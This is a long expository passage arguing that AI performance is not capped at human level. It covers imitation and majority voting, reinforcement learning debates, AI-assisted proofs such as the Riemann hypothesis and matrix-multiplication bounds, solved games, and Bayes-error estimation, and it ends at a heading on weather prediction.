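Learning from people does keep a machine at human level in some narrow cases. Suppose a machine learns from one chess player, and we score it by how often it picks the move she would have picked. She gets full marks by definition, even for her blunders, and the machine loses a mark whenever it finds a better move. If we count games won instead, a faithful copy of her still does no better than she does.

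The argument does not hold for all learners, since pupils often outdo their teachers. A defender can fairly answer that pupils also practise, read other books and find out for themselves what works, while an imitator only copies. But then the argument no longer applies once a machine can do any of these things.

### Teachers who make different mistakes

Suppose that eleven advisers answer yes-or-no questions, that each is right 70% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

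Σ C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11, which is about 0.92

A pupil that always repeats the answer most of its teachers give is right 92% of the time, even though each teacher is right only 70% of the time. With 101 such teachers, the majority would hardly ever be wrong.

Majority voting helps less when advisers share errors. Suppose that all the advisers learned from a textbook that is wrong about a fifth of the questions, and that on the rest each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each adviser is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only 80% of the time, and adding more advisers doesn't help. On questions where a popular misconception leaves each adviser only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time, which is worse than any one of them.

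A language model learns from many people at once, so it could benefit in the same way. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when it does. They assumed that a model learns perfectly from several experts who each supply an equal share of the examples. The model then gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. They proved that the imitation argument is correct for a model that picks its answers with those probabilities, because its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's.

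But people rarely use a model in quite this way. They can set its *temperature*, τ, which controls how strongly it favors the most likely answers. In the usual version, an answer with probability p gets a new probability proportional to p^(1/τ). Suppose that weak chess players find the good move in some position 60% of the time, and split the rest evenly among three blunders. At a temperature of 1, the model plays the good move 60% of the time, just as they do. At 0.5 it plays it 87% of the time, and near zero practically always. Lowering the temperature therefore has much the same effect as taking a majority vote.

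Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, using about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They trained three small models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. The training data contained only the moves and results, without the rules or any view of the board. To rate the models, the team had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. A model lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

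At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. A player at that level should score more than nine points out of ten against a player rated 1000. At higher temperatures, the models lost their advantage over the players they learned from. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. The lower temperature raised the chance of winning by about two percentage points a move on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensibly and then blunder, each in their own way.

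The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The team's explanation is that random errors account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not between players rated 1500 and 2000. The players in the third group also varied less in their moves, at least in positions common enough to measure. Pooling stopped helping well below the level of good club players, let alone the best human players. The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never outdo its teachers, but Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

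The people a model learns from differ in what they know as well as in the errors they make. In work published in 2025, Natalie Abreu and several of the original team distinguished three ways a model could outdo these people. It can cancel their errors, as in the chess experiment. It can rely on different people for different questions, which helps if one knows openings and another knows endgames. It can also combine pieces of knowledge that no one person had all of.

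People have made discoveries by combining knowledge in this way. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers linked Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, to thick blood, and that others reported that fish oil thins blood. Hardly anyone had read both sets of papers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave the idea some support. A model that has learned from most of the medical literature has far more chances to make such connections than any reader.

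Predicting text can also take more skill than writing it. In 2023 Yudkowsky gave the example of the results section of a scientific paper. A chemist who writes one has already run the experiment and only has to report what happened, while a model that predicts the same words has to work out what happened. No model does this perfectly, but training still rewards better predictions after the model knows as much chemistry as the author.

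### Learning from results

A machine can leave its teachers behind more completely if it learns from whether its attempts succeed. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Yudkowsky used against Chollet, had no human teachers. It started with random moves and improved in a loop:

1. In each position, a neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning.
2. The program uses these suggestions to look ahead along many possible continuations, and plays the move that turns out best.
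3. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its suggestions are closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
4. With the improved network, the next search is better too.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind, the company that built it, also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but it was the weaker player.

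Developers now train language models in a related way, by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the simplest version for mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and gets a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives automatic checking as one reason this kind of training became central to models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. In the mathematics version, somebody must already know the answer. But a program can test computer code or check a formal proof that nobody has written before, and then the reward does not depend on what people have achieved.

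In Go, one side wins every game, so even a beginner playing against itself learns something. But a mathematical problem can be so hard that every attempt fails and gets a reward of 0, and the model then learns nothing from it. Since 2025, researchers have therefore disputed whether this training adds abilities to a language model or only brings out those it already had.

Much of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then

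pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), they found that standard training often made a model more likely to solve a problem in a single attempt, but did not increase the range of problems it could solve in many attempts, and sometimes reduced that range.

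An invented example shows how both can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B, because training concentrated its attempts on the approach that works for A. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

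*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues the opposite, that training gives models new abilities. It holds that a model can improve at small steps it sometimes gets right, then combine them into long chains of reasoning that the original model could not produce. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It succeeds about once in a million attempts, so in practice nobody would see it succeed. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model succeeds about 36% of the time. Part of the dispute seems to be about whether to call this a new ability or a sharper old one.

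The paper on curriculum learning takes a middle position. It accepts that standard training has no good way to get a model past its original limits, because the model earns no reward on the problems that would teach it most. But it argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can get the model further. Human pupils need the same help, since they don't learn algebra by repeatedly attempting problems they never get right.

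Even the more pessimistic view does not imply a human-level ceiling. The limit that Yue and colleagues describe is what the original model can reach in many attempts, and there is no reason that should stop at what the best person can do. Rare successes are also very useful when a machine can check them. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average will almost always fail on a single attempt, but with 30,000 attempts and a reliable checker it has a 95% chance of finding a solution.

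### A proposed limit on creativity

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, has proposed a ceiling for tasks where checks are harder to come by. The University of South Australia (2025), where he works, announced that language models have a built-in mathematical limit on creativity and will never rival the most creative people. According to PsyPost's *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur level creativity*, he models creativity, C, as the product of effectiveness, E, and novelty, N, each on a scale from 0 to 1. He reasons that a language model is effective when it chooses probable words, and that probable words are not novel. If one falls exactly as the other rises, then

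C = E × N and N = 1 − E, so C = E × (1 − E)

This is greatest when E is one half, and the maximum is 0.25.

The algebra is correct, and multiplying makes sense because an idea that is only novel or only useful isn't creative. The limit comes entirely from the assumption that N = 1 − E. If a model could reach 0.9 on both N and E, its score would be 0.81.

That assumption treats a probable word as an effective one, and it could be applied equally to people. Every word a novelist writes also has some probability, given the words before it. If effectiveness is that probability and novelty is one minus that probability, no novelist can score above 0.25 either. Cropley could say that a novelist's effectiveness is something else, such as how well a passage moves its readers. But then we should measure the machine the same way, and we no longer have a reason to think effectiveness must fall as novelty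 rises.

A work can also be new even if none of its words is surprising, just as most original ideas are expressed in ordinary words. If a model writes 100 words, each of which had a probability of one half, the chance of that exact passage is less than one in 10³⁰, so the passage is almost certainly new.

Cropley is right that there is some trade-off between strangeness and accuracy. If we raise a model's temperature, it writes stranger things and makes more mistakes. But this trade-off describes one model with one way of choosing words, much as the best split of a fixed energy budget describes one size of brain. A better model can be more accurate at the same level of strangeness. We can also have a model propose a thousand strange ideas and keep the one that works, if we can identify it. This is easy for a proof but very hard for a novel, so a limit on machine novelists is more plausible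 than a limit on machine mathematicians. Showing such a limit would still require evidence about novels, which the formula doesn't provide.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is where machines have most clearly gone beyond what people had done. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and has precise consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude.

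He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the usual statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers written by different people had accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 of the proof's modules passed.

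Claude cannot have copied this proof, because no text it learned from contained it. It did use a great deal of human mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But the conclusion of the imitation argument was that a pupil cannot outdo its teachers, and even if Claude only recombined what people had taught it, none of them had managed this proof.

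It is less clear how much the machine did alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered the work to the right counterpart of that setting. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He mentions dozens of surprising contributions from Claude, including the suggestion that the length of a certain chain of constructions should grow in proportion to the square root of the numbers in question.

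Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, objects to the widespread impression that AI solved the problem by itself. He thinks current AI could not have done so, because an exceptional mathematician guided it for months. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes the same work as "judicious and patient prompting". The two descriptions are compatible, but neither shows whether a less gifted guide, or none, would have been enough. Finding out would require repeating the work with different guides, which is no longer possible now that the proof is public.

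So the proof is evidence about a mathematician working with a machine. Together they went beyond the human maximum, if we count only people working without AI. Other results from the same autumn involved less guidance. Torres cites a report in Quanta Magazine that most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

The comparison with unaided people may also change. Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent years working without AI on a proof of the hypothesis, and a colleague posted the 940-page draft on the same day as Alpöge's announcement. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. If Masullo can repair them, the hypothesis will turn out to have been within one person's reach.

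### The invariant subspace problem

A second result, about operators, is better evidence about machines alone. An *operator* is a rule that turns each vector in a space into another vector and respects addition and scaling. For example, rotating ordinary space about an axis moves most vectors but leaves those on the axis unchanged. The axis is an *invariant subspace*, a part of the space whose vectors stay within it when the operator is applied. The problem was whether every bounded operator on a *Hilbert space*, the standard infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, has a closed invariant subspace besides the zero vector and the whole space. A bounded operator cannot stretch vectors by more than some fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains all its limit points.

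In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace on other infinite-dimensional spaces, but the question remained open for Hilbert space. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a proof, found by an internal research version of Claude, that such an operator exists on Hilbert space too. *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (Kowal, 2026) reports that mathematicians had puzzled over the question for decades. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that volunteers rebuilt the proof from its source code and that three independent checkers accepted it.

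Anthropic credits the result to the model. Its researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. People also chose the problem, built Lean and wrote the mathematics that Claude learned from, but nobody seems to have guided it towards the construction the way Alpöge did for the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is short, at 3,753 lines of Lean, and the mathematician Cătălin Badea has already published an explanation of it for human readers.

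### What the long failures had shown

Before November, few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. In August an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound related to the hypothesis, which took two sessions, according to Anthropic. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week before. A week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035.

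People had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, but that did not establish a limit on machines, because a problem can stay open for several reasons. The statement may be false, have no proof, have a proof too long for people to write, or have a short proof that nobody has thought of. No machine could prove the statement in the first two cases, but one might in the other two. We could not determine which case applied from the failures alone. People had also solved problems that had been open even longer, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, which stood for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

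The mathematicians' failures weren't independent evidence either. Each mathematician has time to master only a few areas, so if a proof needed ideas from a great many, they would all tend to fail for the same reason.

The proof's length may also have been an obstacle. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the written version runs to about 60,000 pages. At a page an hour and forty hours a week, a person would need nearly thirty years just to write it down. But Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary, so a person might have managed a shorter version.

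The proof for the invariant subspace problem is short enough for one mathematician to explain within days, so its length cannot explain why people failed to find it. Perhaps too many were trying to prove the opposite. Two preprints from 2023, one by Enflo, claimed that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. Whatever the reason, people failed for decades to find a short solution that they could understand as soon as they saw it.

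Counting only the successes would be the opposite mistake. AI companies announce the problems their models solve but seldom the ones they fail to solve, so a list of solved problems could consist of those that happen to suit machines. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that this suspicion was reasonable for earlier results but not for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as the test. He is right about this one problem, but we can't infer from it what share of open problems machines could now solve.

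Marcus also doubts that the success will carry over to other fields. Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written in it over many years, and he points out that medicine, biology and business have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not generalise to much else. This seems too pessimistic, since Deep Blue could only play chess, while the models that prove theorems also write programs and answer questions about medicine. But Marcus is right that the method depends on fast, cheap and reliable checks. Medicine can check a treatment with a clinical trial, but trials take years, cost a lot and sometimes give the wrong answer, so no machine can learn medicine from five million of them as AlphaGo Zero learned Go from five million games.

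## Finding a task's ceiling without relying on human scores

Every task limits how well a machine can do, however the machine learns. Researchers can sometimes find this limit without using anyone's scores. For some games, they can compute the result of perfect play. For other tasks, they can prove a bound that holds for every method, measure how much of the outcome is chance, or simulate the process that people are trying to predict. A computed result is certain, but the accuracy of a simulation depends on its model.

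### Checkers

Checkers involves no luck or hidden information, so if both sides play perfectly, every position is either a win for one of them or a draw. In principle, anyone can find out which by working backwards from the end of the game:

1. A player who cannot move has lost.
2. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. It is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
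4. Any position that these rules never settle is a draw.

Checkers is hard to solve because it has so many positions, 5 × 10²⁰ according to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2007) avoided examining most of them. They computed the exact value of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start of the game until the lines of play they needed reached one of these positions. To prove that a player can avoid losing, they had to consider every move the opponent might make, but only one good reply to each. After 18 years of work, they proved that perfect play leads to a draw. The journalist Kenneth Chang reported that a hobbyist had confirmed major parts of the proof with a separate program.

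The best human checkers player came close to the ceiling for avoiding defeat. Marion Tinsley, a professor of mathematics, had lost only three tournament games since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, though other counts are a little higher. In 1992 he narrowly beat Chinook, the program that Schaeffer's team had built, and IEEE Spectrum's *checkers solved* (2007) notes that he had to withdraw from a rematch in 1994. Someone who hardly ever loses, even to a strong program, is almost as good at avoiding defeat as a perfect player would be, so checkers left very little room for improvement on that measure.

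Even so, checkers experts were wrong about some positions. Discover's *The Next Jump in Artificial Intelligence* shows one that masters had considered a certain White win for 97 years, until Chinook refuted them in less than a second.

The proof also gives the ceiling only against a perfect opponent. The ceiling is higher against people, because they make mistakes, which a good player can provoke. Schaeffer said that Tinsley's opponents played dull games in the hope of a draw. Nobody has worked out how often the best possible player would have beaten them anyway.

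### Chess and Go

Nobody has solved chess, which has at least 10⁴⁰ positions, about 20 billion billion times as many as checkers. But a program that beats every human shows that the ceiling for chess is at least the program's level.

Chess ratings give a rough idea of the gap. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating, 2882, is the human record. The program Stockfish is rated above 3600 on the main computer lists. With a gap of 750 points, the weaker player should score about 1.3 points in 100 games. This comparison is rough because programs earn their ratings against other programs. Handicap games provide a more direct comparison. A version of another program, Leela Chess Zero, has beaten many grandmasters in fast games despite starting without one of its knights.

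Some chess masters thought they were close to the limit. José Raúl Capablanca, the world champion from 1921 to 1927, worried that the leading players knew chess so well that they would soon be able to draw at will, and he proposed a larger board with extra pieces. He was probably right that perfect play leads to a draw, since the best programs nearly always draw with each other from the normal starting position. Organisers now make them start from positions that favour one side. But he was wrong about how close the masters were to perfect play, because they drew with one another only by being about equally good.

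Computers have solved every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, which gives an exact standard for that part of the game. For more than a century, experts believed that a player with a king and knight could usually hold out against a king and two bishops by using a defensive set-up that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 the computer scientist Ken Thompson worked through all the positions and found that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take dozens of accurate moves.

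Go masters were more modest. They measure a difference in strength by how many extra stones the weaker player needs at the start for an even game. Before 2016, professionals often guessed that they would need about three against a perfect player. Around New Year 2017, a version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row against leading professionals. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, concluded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go." A year later he lost to Tencent's program Fine Art even though he started with two extra stones.

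Top professionals now need a handicap of two or three stones against the best programs, so their old guess would be about right if those programs played almost perfectly, but they don't. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat the leading program KataGo in 14 games out of 15 by slowly surrounding its groups of stones, a plan that another program had found. KataGo could beat any professional but missed a danger that many amateurs would have seen. A program's level, like a human record, therefore shows that the ceiling is at least that high and may be a good deal higher.

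### How fast anyone can multiply matrices

For some tasks, mathematicians can prove a limit on every possible method without finding the best one. Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is a clear example. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs n multiplications for each of the n² numbers in the result, or n³ in all. The exponent ω (omega) is the lowest power such that roughly n^ω operations are enough when n is large. A lower exponent means a faster method, so a lower limit on ω is a ceiling on performance. We know that ω is at least 2 because any method has to produce n² numbers.

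In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of smaller blocks, and each block can be divided in the same way. Each time the size doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of seven instead of eight, so multiplying n × n matrices takes a number of steps that grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81. In general, a scheme that multiplies v × v matrices with r multiplications gives an exponent of log r / log v.

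Others then found better schemes for larger blocks. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues reported a further small improvement in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*. They used AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves computer programs by repeatedly changing and testing them.

| Date | ω is at most | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | Schoolbook method |
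| 1969 | 2.81 | Strassen |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd |
| 2025 | 2.371339 | Alman and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | Dupont and colleagues |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI |

Between 1990 and August 2026 the exponent fell by only 0.005. All the results of that period refined one technique, the *laser method*, which was close to its limit. Andris Ambainis and colleagues proved in 2015 that a broad class of refinements to it could never get below about 2.31. In October 2026 OpenAI's system took a different approach, which starts from the multiplication of polynomials, and reached 9/4, or 2.25. Shrinking improvements can be a sign of a nearby limit, as they were for forecasters' errors, but anyone who relied on them here would have put the limit too high, at about 2.37.

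Human researchers soon confirmed this. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, proved the same bound with an explicit algorithm. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam proved that no combination of the new approach's ingredients can give an exponent below 9/4. But this was again a limit on one approach, and somebody might still have found another that reached 2.

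On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that nobody will, because the exponent is exactly 9/4. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains the argument, which in outline goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4.
2. Then one could use it to shrink a certain kind of network, which checks whether the words in a list are all different, and shrink the result again as often as one liked.
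3. A separate theorem gives a minimum cost for such networks.
4. Repeated shrinking would bring the cost below this minimum, so the algorithm cannot exist.

The theorem covers every procedure that uses ordinary arithmetic, so it applies to people and machines alike. It shows that multiplying two n × n matrices of any size takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method needs a trillion multiplications, and no machine using ordinary arithmetic can do it with fewer than 500 million multiplications or divisions.

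Experts had overestimated the room for improvement, whereas most people who argue for ceilings underestimate it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in a blog post on the result (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026) that he had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. He was sceptical, but only because he saw no strong argument either way. Those who expected 2 thought the best exponent in 2025 was 0.37 above the limit, but it was only 0.12 above the true limit of 2.25. Maier suggests that the true value explains why decades of work stalled near 2.37. It does explain why nobody reached 2, but the limits of the laser method better explain why progress stopped at 2.37 when 2.25 was possible.

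A bound like this holds only for the quantity in the theorem. The exponent describes how the number of operations grows, and a machine with more processors can finish the same operations sooner. It can also save work if the matrices have many zeros or if an approximate answer will do. The exponent is also a weak guide to practical speed. Pass calls his own algorithm "galactic" because it would save work only on matrices far too large for anyone to use.

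The same evening, OpenAI released a similar result about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Since the 1960s, the best known method had needed about N log N steps for N measurements. Aaronson reports that methods that only add and scale the measurements can do it in about N times the square root of log N steps, again with a proof that no such method can be faster. Many people had assumed that the older method was the best possible.

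### Outcomes that are partly chance

Few tasks outside mathematics have a proven limit, but many have one because part of the outcome is chance. Suppose that a classifier has to answer yes or no, and that p is the probability that the right answer is yes, given everything the classifier has to go on. The best it can do is to choose the more likely answer, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two numbers. The average over all cases is the *Bayes error*:

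Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

A probability attached to a case in this way is a *soft label*. Here is the calculation for five cases:

| Soft label p | Chance that the best guess is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 0 |

The numbers on the right add up to 0.81, and dividing by five gives 0.162. On cases like these, no person or machine can be wrong less than 16.2% of the time in the long run.

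Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed estimating the Bayes error in just this way. The method needs no trained model, and it doesn't even need the cases themselves, so a hospital could supply its doctors' probabilities without releasing any patient's records. It does need a reasonable number of cases. If the soft labels are correct, then with a probability of at least 95% the estimate from n cases lies within

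√(ln 40 / 8n)

of the true value. For five cases this margin is 0.30, which makes the estimate almost useless. For 10,000 cases it is less than 0.007.

The hard part is getting correct soft labels. A common approach is to show each case to many people and use the share who answer yes. With too few people, the task looks more predictable than it is. If only one person labels each case, every soft label is 0 or 1 and the estimated Bayes error is zero. If two people label a case that is really a toss-up, they agree half the time, so the estimated error for such cases averages 0.25 instead of 0.5. With fifty people, it averages about 0.44. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias is always downward, and that it shrinks quickly as more people label each case if most cases are clear.

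Like other ceilings, this one depends on the measure used. If one patient in 100 has a disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is wrong only 1% of the time. In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) therefore extend the method to other measures, including the *balanced error rate*, which averages the error rates among the sick and the healthy. By that measure, the same program has an error rate of 50%. They also point out that when a model is already close to the optimum, training a larger one is unlikely to help.

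### The best human team as a stand-in

Most developers have no soft labels, so they often use human performance as a stand-in for the ceiling. In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), the computer scientist Andrew Ng shows how to do this with the example of a program that makes diagnoses from X-rays. People with only basic training are wrong on 15% of the images, junior doctors on 10%, experienced doctors on 5%, and a small team of doctors who discuss each image on 2%. The team's result shows that the lowest possible error is 2% or lower, so Ng would use 2% as the estimate.

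The rule is useful for a program that is well behind people. If the program gets 10% of the images wrong, at least eight percentage points of its error are avoidable, so its developers know it can improve. But the rule gives no reason to stop at 2%, because a team's score can prove that an error rate is possible but not that a lower one is impossible. In one of Ng's own examples, a program transcribes noisy recordings with 8% error, compared with 10% for people.

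Even the claim that the optimum cannot be above 2% depends on two conditions. The first is that the doctors and the program have the same information. If the doctors also know the patients' symptoms, the lowest possible error from the image alone could be 4%, and the developers would be aiming for an error rate that no program could reach.

The other condition is that somebody knows the right answers independently of the people whose errors we are counting. Ng's letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* discusses this. Suppose one inspector decides which phones have scratched screens, and a second inspector disagrees about one phone in ten. By the usual calculation, human accuracy is 90%. But the 10% is only disagreement, perhaps because the inspectors differ on how long a scratch must be to count. If they agree on a threshold of 1.5 millimetres, human accuracy rises even though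 neither has become better at seeing scratches. A machine that scored 95% against the first inspector's answers would have learned that inspector's habits, and we could not infer that it was better than the inspectors at finding scratches. With cancer, by contrast, a tissue sample can settle what an X-ray showed.

### An estimate that a model beat

In 2022 Ishida and colleagues studied CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles used to test image classifiers. About fifty people had labelled each of its 10,000 test pictures, which gave the team soft labels. The team sorted the ten types of picture into two groups in several ways, such as animals and artefacts, and estimated the Bayes error for each grouping. A neural network called a Vision Transformer had a lower error than the estimate every time, which should have been impossible. On one version of the task it got only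 about five of the 10,000 pictures wrong.

No classifier can beat the true Bayes error in the long run, so either the network had an unfair advantage or the estimate was too high. Ishida and colleagues first suspected an unfair advantage, because some test pictures were near-copies of training pictures. They replaced the copies and also tried an entirely new test set. The network did worse on the new set but still beat the estimate. The number of labellers can't explain an estimate that is too high, because having too few makes the estimate too low, and Ushio and colleagues calculated that the effect here was at most 0.3 percentage points.

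The explanation is that the two sets of labels came mostly from different versions of the pictures. CIFAR-10's creators found the pictures by searching the internet for words such as "frog", shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and had people remove the obvious mistakes. The official label therefore came mostly from the full-sized picture. The people who gave the soft labels saw only the shrunken version and had to choose among ten categories. They were often unsure, and the formula treated their uncertainty as randomness in the task itself.

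The network also saw only the shrunken pictures, so the pixels must have contained enough information to recover nearly all the official labels, and people had failed to use some of it. The estimate therefore partly measured human eyesight, not only chance, and anyone who used it as a ceiling for machines would have been making a ceiling argument without noticing. When Ishida and colleagues instead scored the network against labels drawn at random from the people's answers, its error was no longer below the estimate. We should expect this, because if 80% of people call a picture a frog, even a perfect classifier will disagree with a randomly chosen person 20% of the time.

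Ushio and colleagues found a partial remedy, which needs one official label for each case:

1. Sort the cases by the share of people who answered yes.
2. Replace the shares with new probabilities that never fall as one moves up this order and that fit the official labels as closely as possible.
3. Average min(p, 1 − p) over the new probabilities.

This gave much more reasonable estimates for CIFAR-10. It works even when people are far too unsure, as long as they put the cases in the right order. The order is essential because probabilities can match the overall frequencies and still be useless. If half the pictures show animals, someone who says 50% for every picture is right about the frequency, but the estimated Bayes error is 50%, even if any child could tell the pictures apart.

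The true Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, so Ushio and colleagues had to check such methods indirectly, by adding a known amount of random noise to the labels. If we flip a tenth of all the labels at random, a Bayes error of 0.162 must rise to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.162, or about 0.23. A method is unreliable if its estimate doesn't rise by the right amount. Passing the test shows that a method responds correctly to the added noise, but its estimate of the original Bayes error could still be wrong.

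### Signals that experts cannot see

No remedy of this kind works if people cannot see the signal. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a neural network on photographs of the retina, the back of the eye. Given one picture from a man and one from a woman, the network could tell which was which 97% of the time. Eye specialists had not known that such pictures showed a person's sex, and could do little better than guess. If asked for soft labels, they would have answered 0.5 for nearly every picture, and the estimated Bayes error would have been close to 50%. But the network can sort single pictures by sex with an error of about 9%, if its scores follow bell curves.

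Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported a similar finding in 2022. Neural networks could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, usually with more than 90% success on the same kind of paired test. Radiologists cannot do this. The team tested whether differences in body size, disease or bone density explained the result, and none did. The networks still did fairly well when the images were so blurred that a person could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

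Newer cases are more useful to patients. Radiologists had long thought it impractical to look for pancreatic cancer in CT scans taken without an injected dye, because the tumours barely stand out. In 2023 a Chinese team presented PANDA, a program that found many more of these tumours in such scans than the average radiologist, with fewer false alarms. In January 2026 researchers at Stanford published SleepFM, which uses recordings from one night in a sleep laboratory to estimate a person's later risk of about 130 diseases, including dementia and heart failure. Doctors have used such recordings for decades, but mainly to diagnose sleep disorders.

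Some signals of this kind disappear outside the data in which a network found them. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues showed that a network for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. This helped because pneumonia was much more common at one of the hospitals. The clue lowered the network's error on those images but would be useless at a new hospital. Bayes error therefore depends on the collection of cases as well as the kind of information.

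More information can lower the Bayes error but never raise it, since a classifier can always ignore what it doesn't need. Suppose half of patients with a certain shadow on an X-ray have cancer. Using the X-ray alone, the lowest possible error for these patients is 50%. If a blood test divides them into a group in which 90% have cancer and another in which 10% do, the lowest possible error falls to 10%. Anyone who says that a disease is unpredictable therefore has to specify what information the prediction would be based on.

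Ishida and colleagues estimated that the Bayes error for predicting whether the organisers of a large AI conference would accept a paper was between 6.8% and 9.6%, depending on the year. These figures apply to someone who knows only the reviewers' average score. Someone who had also read the paper and the reviews could probably do better. The data record which papers the organisers accepted, not which were good, so Ushio and colleagues went too far when they later described this quantity as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one.

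### How far ahead anyone can predict the weather

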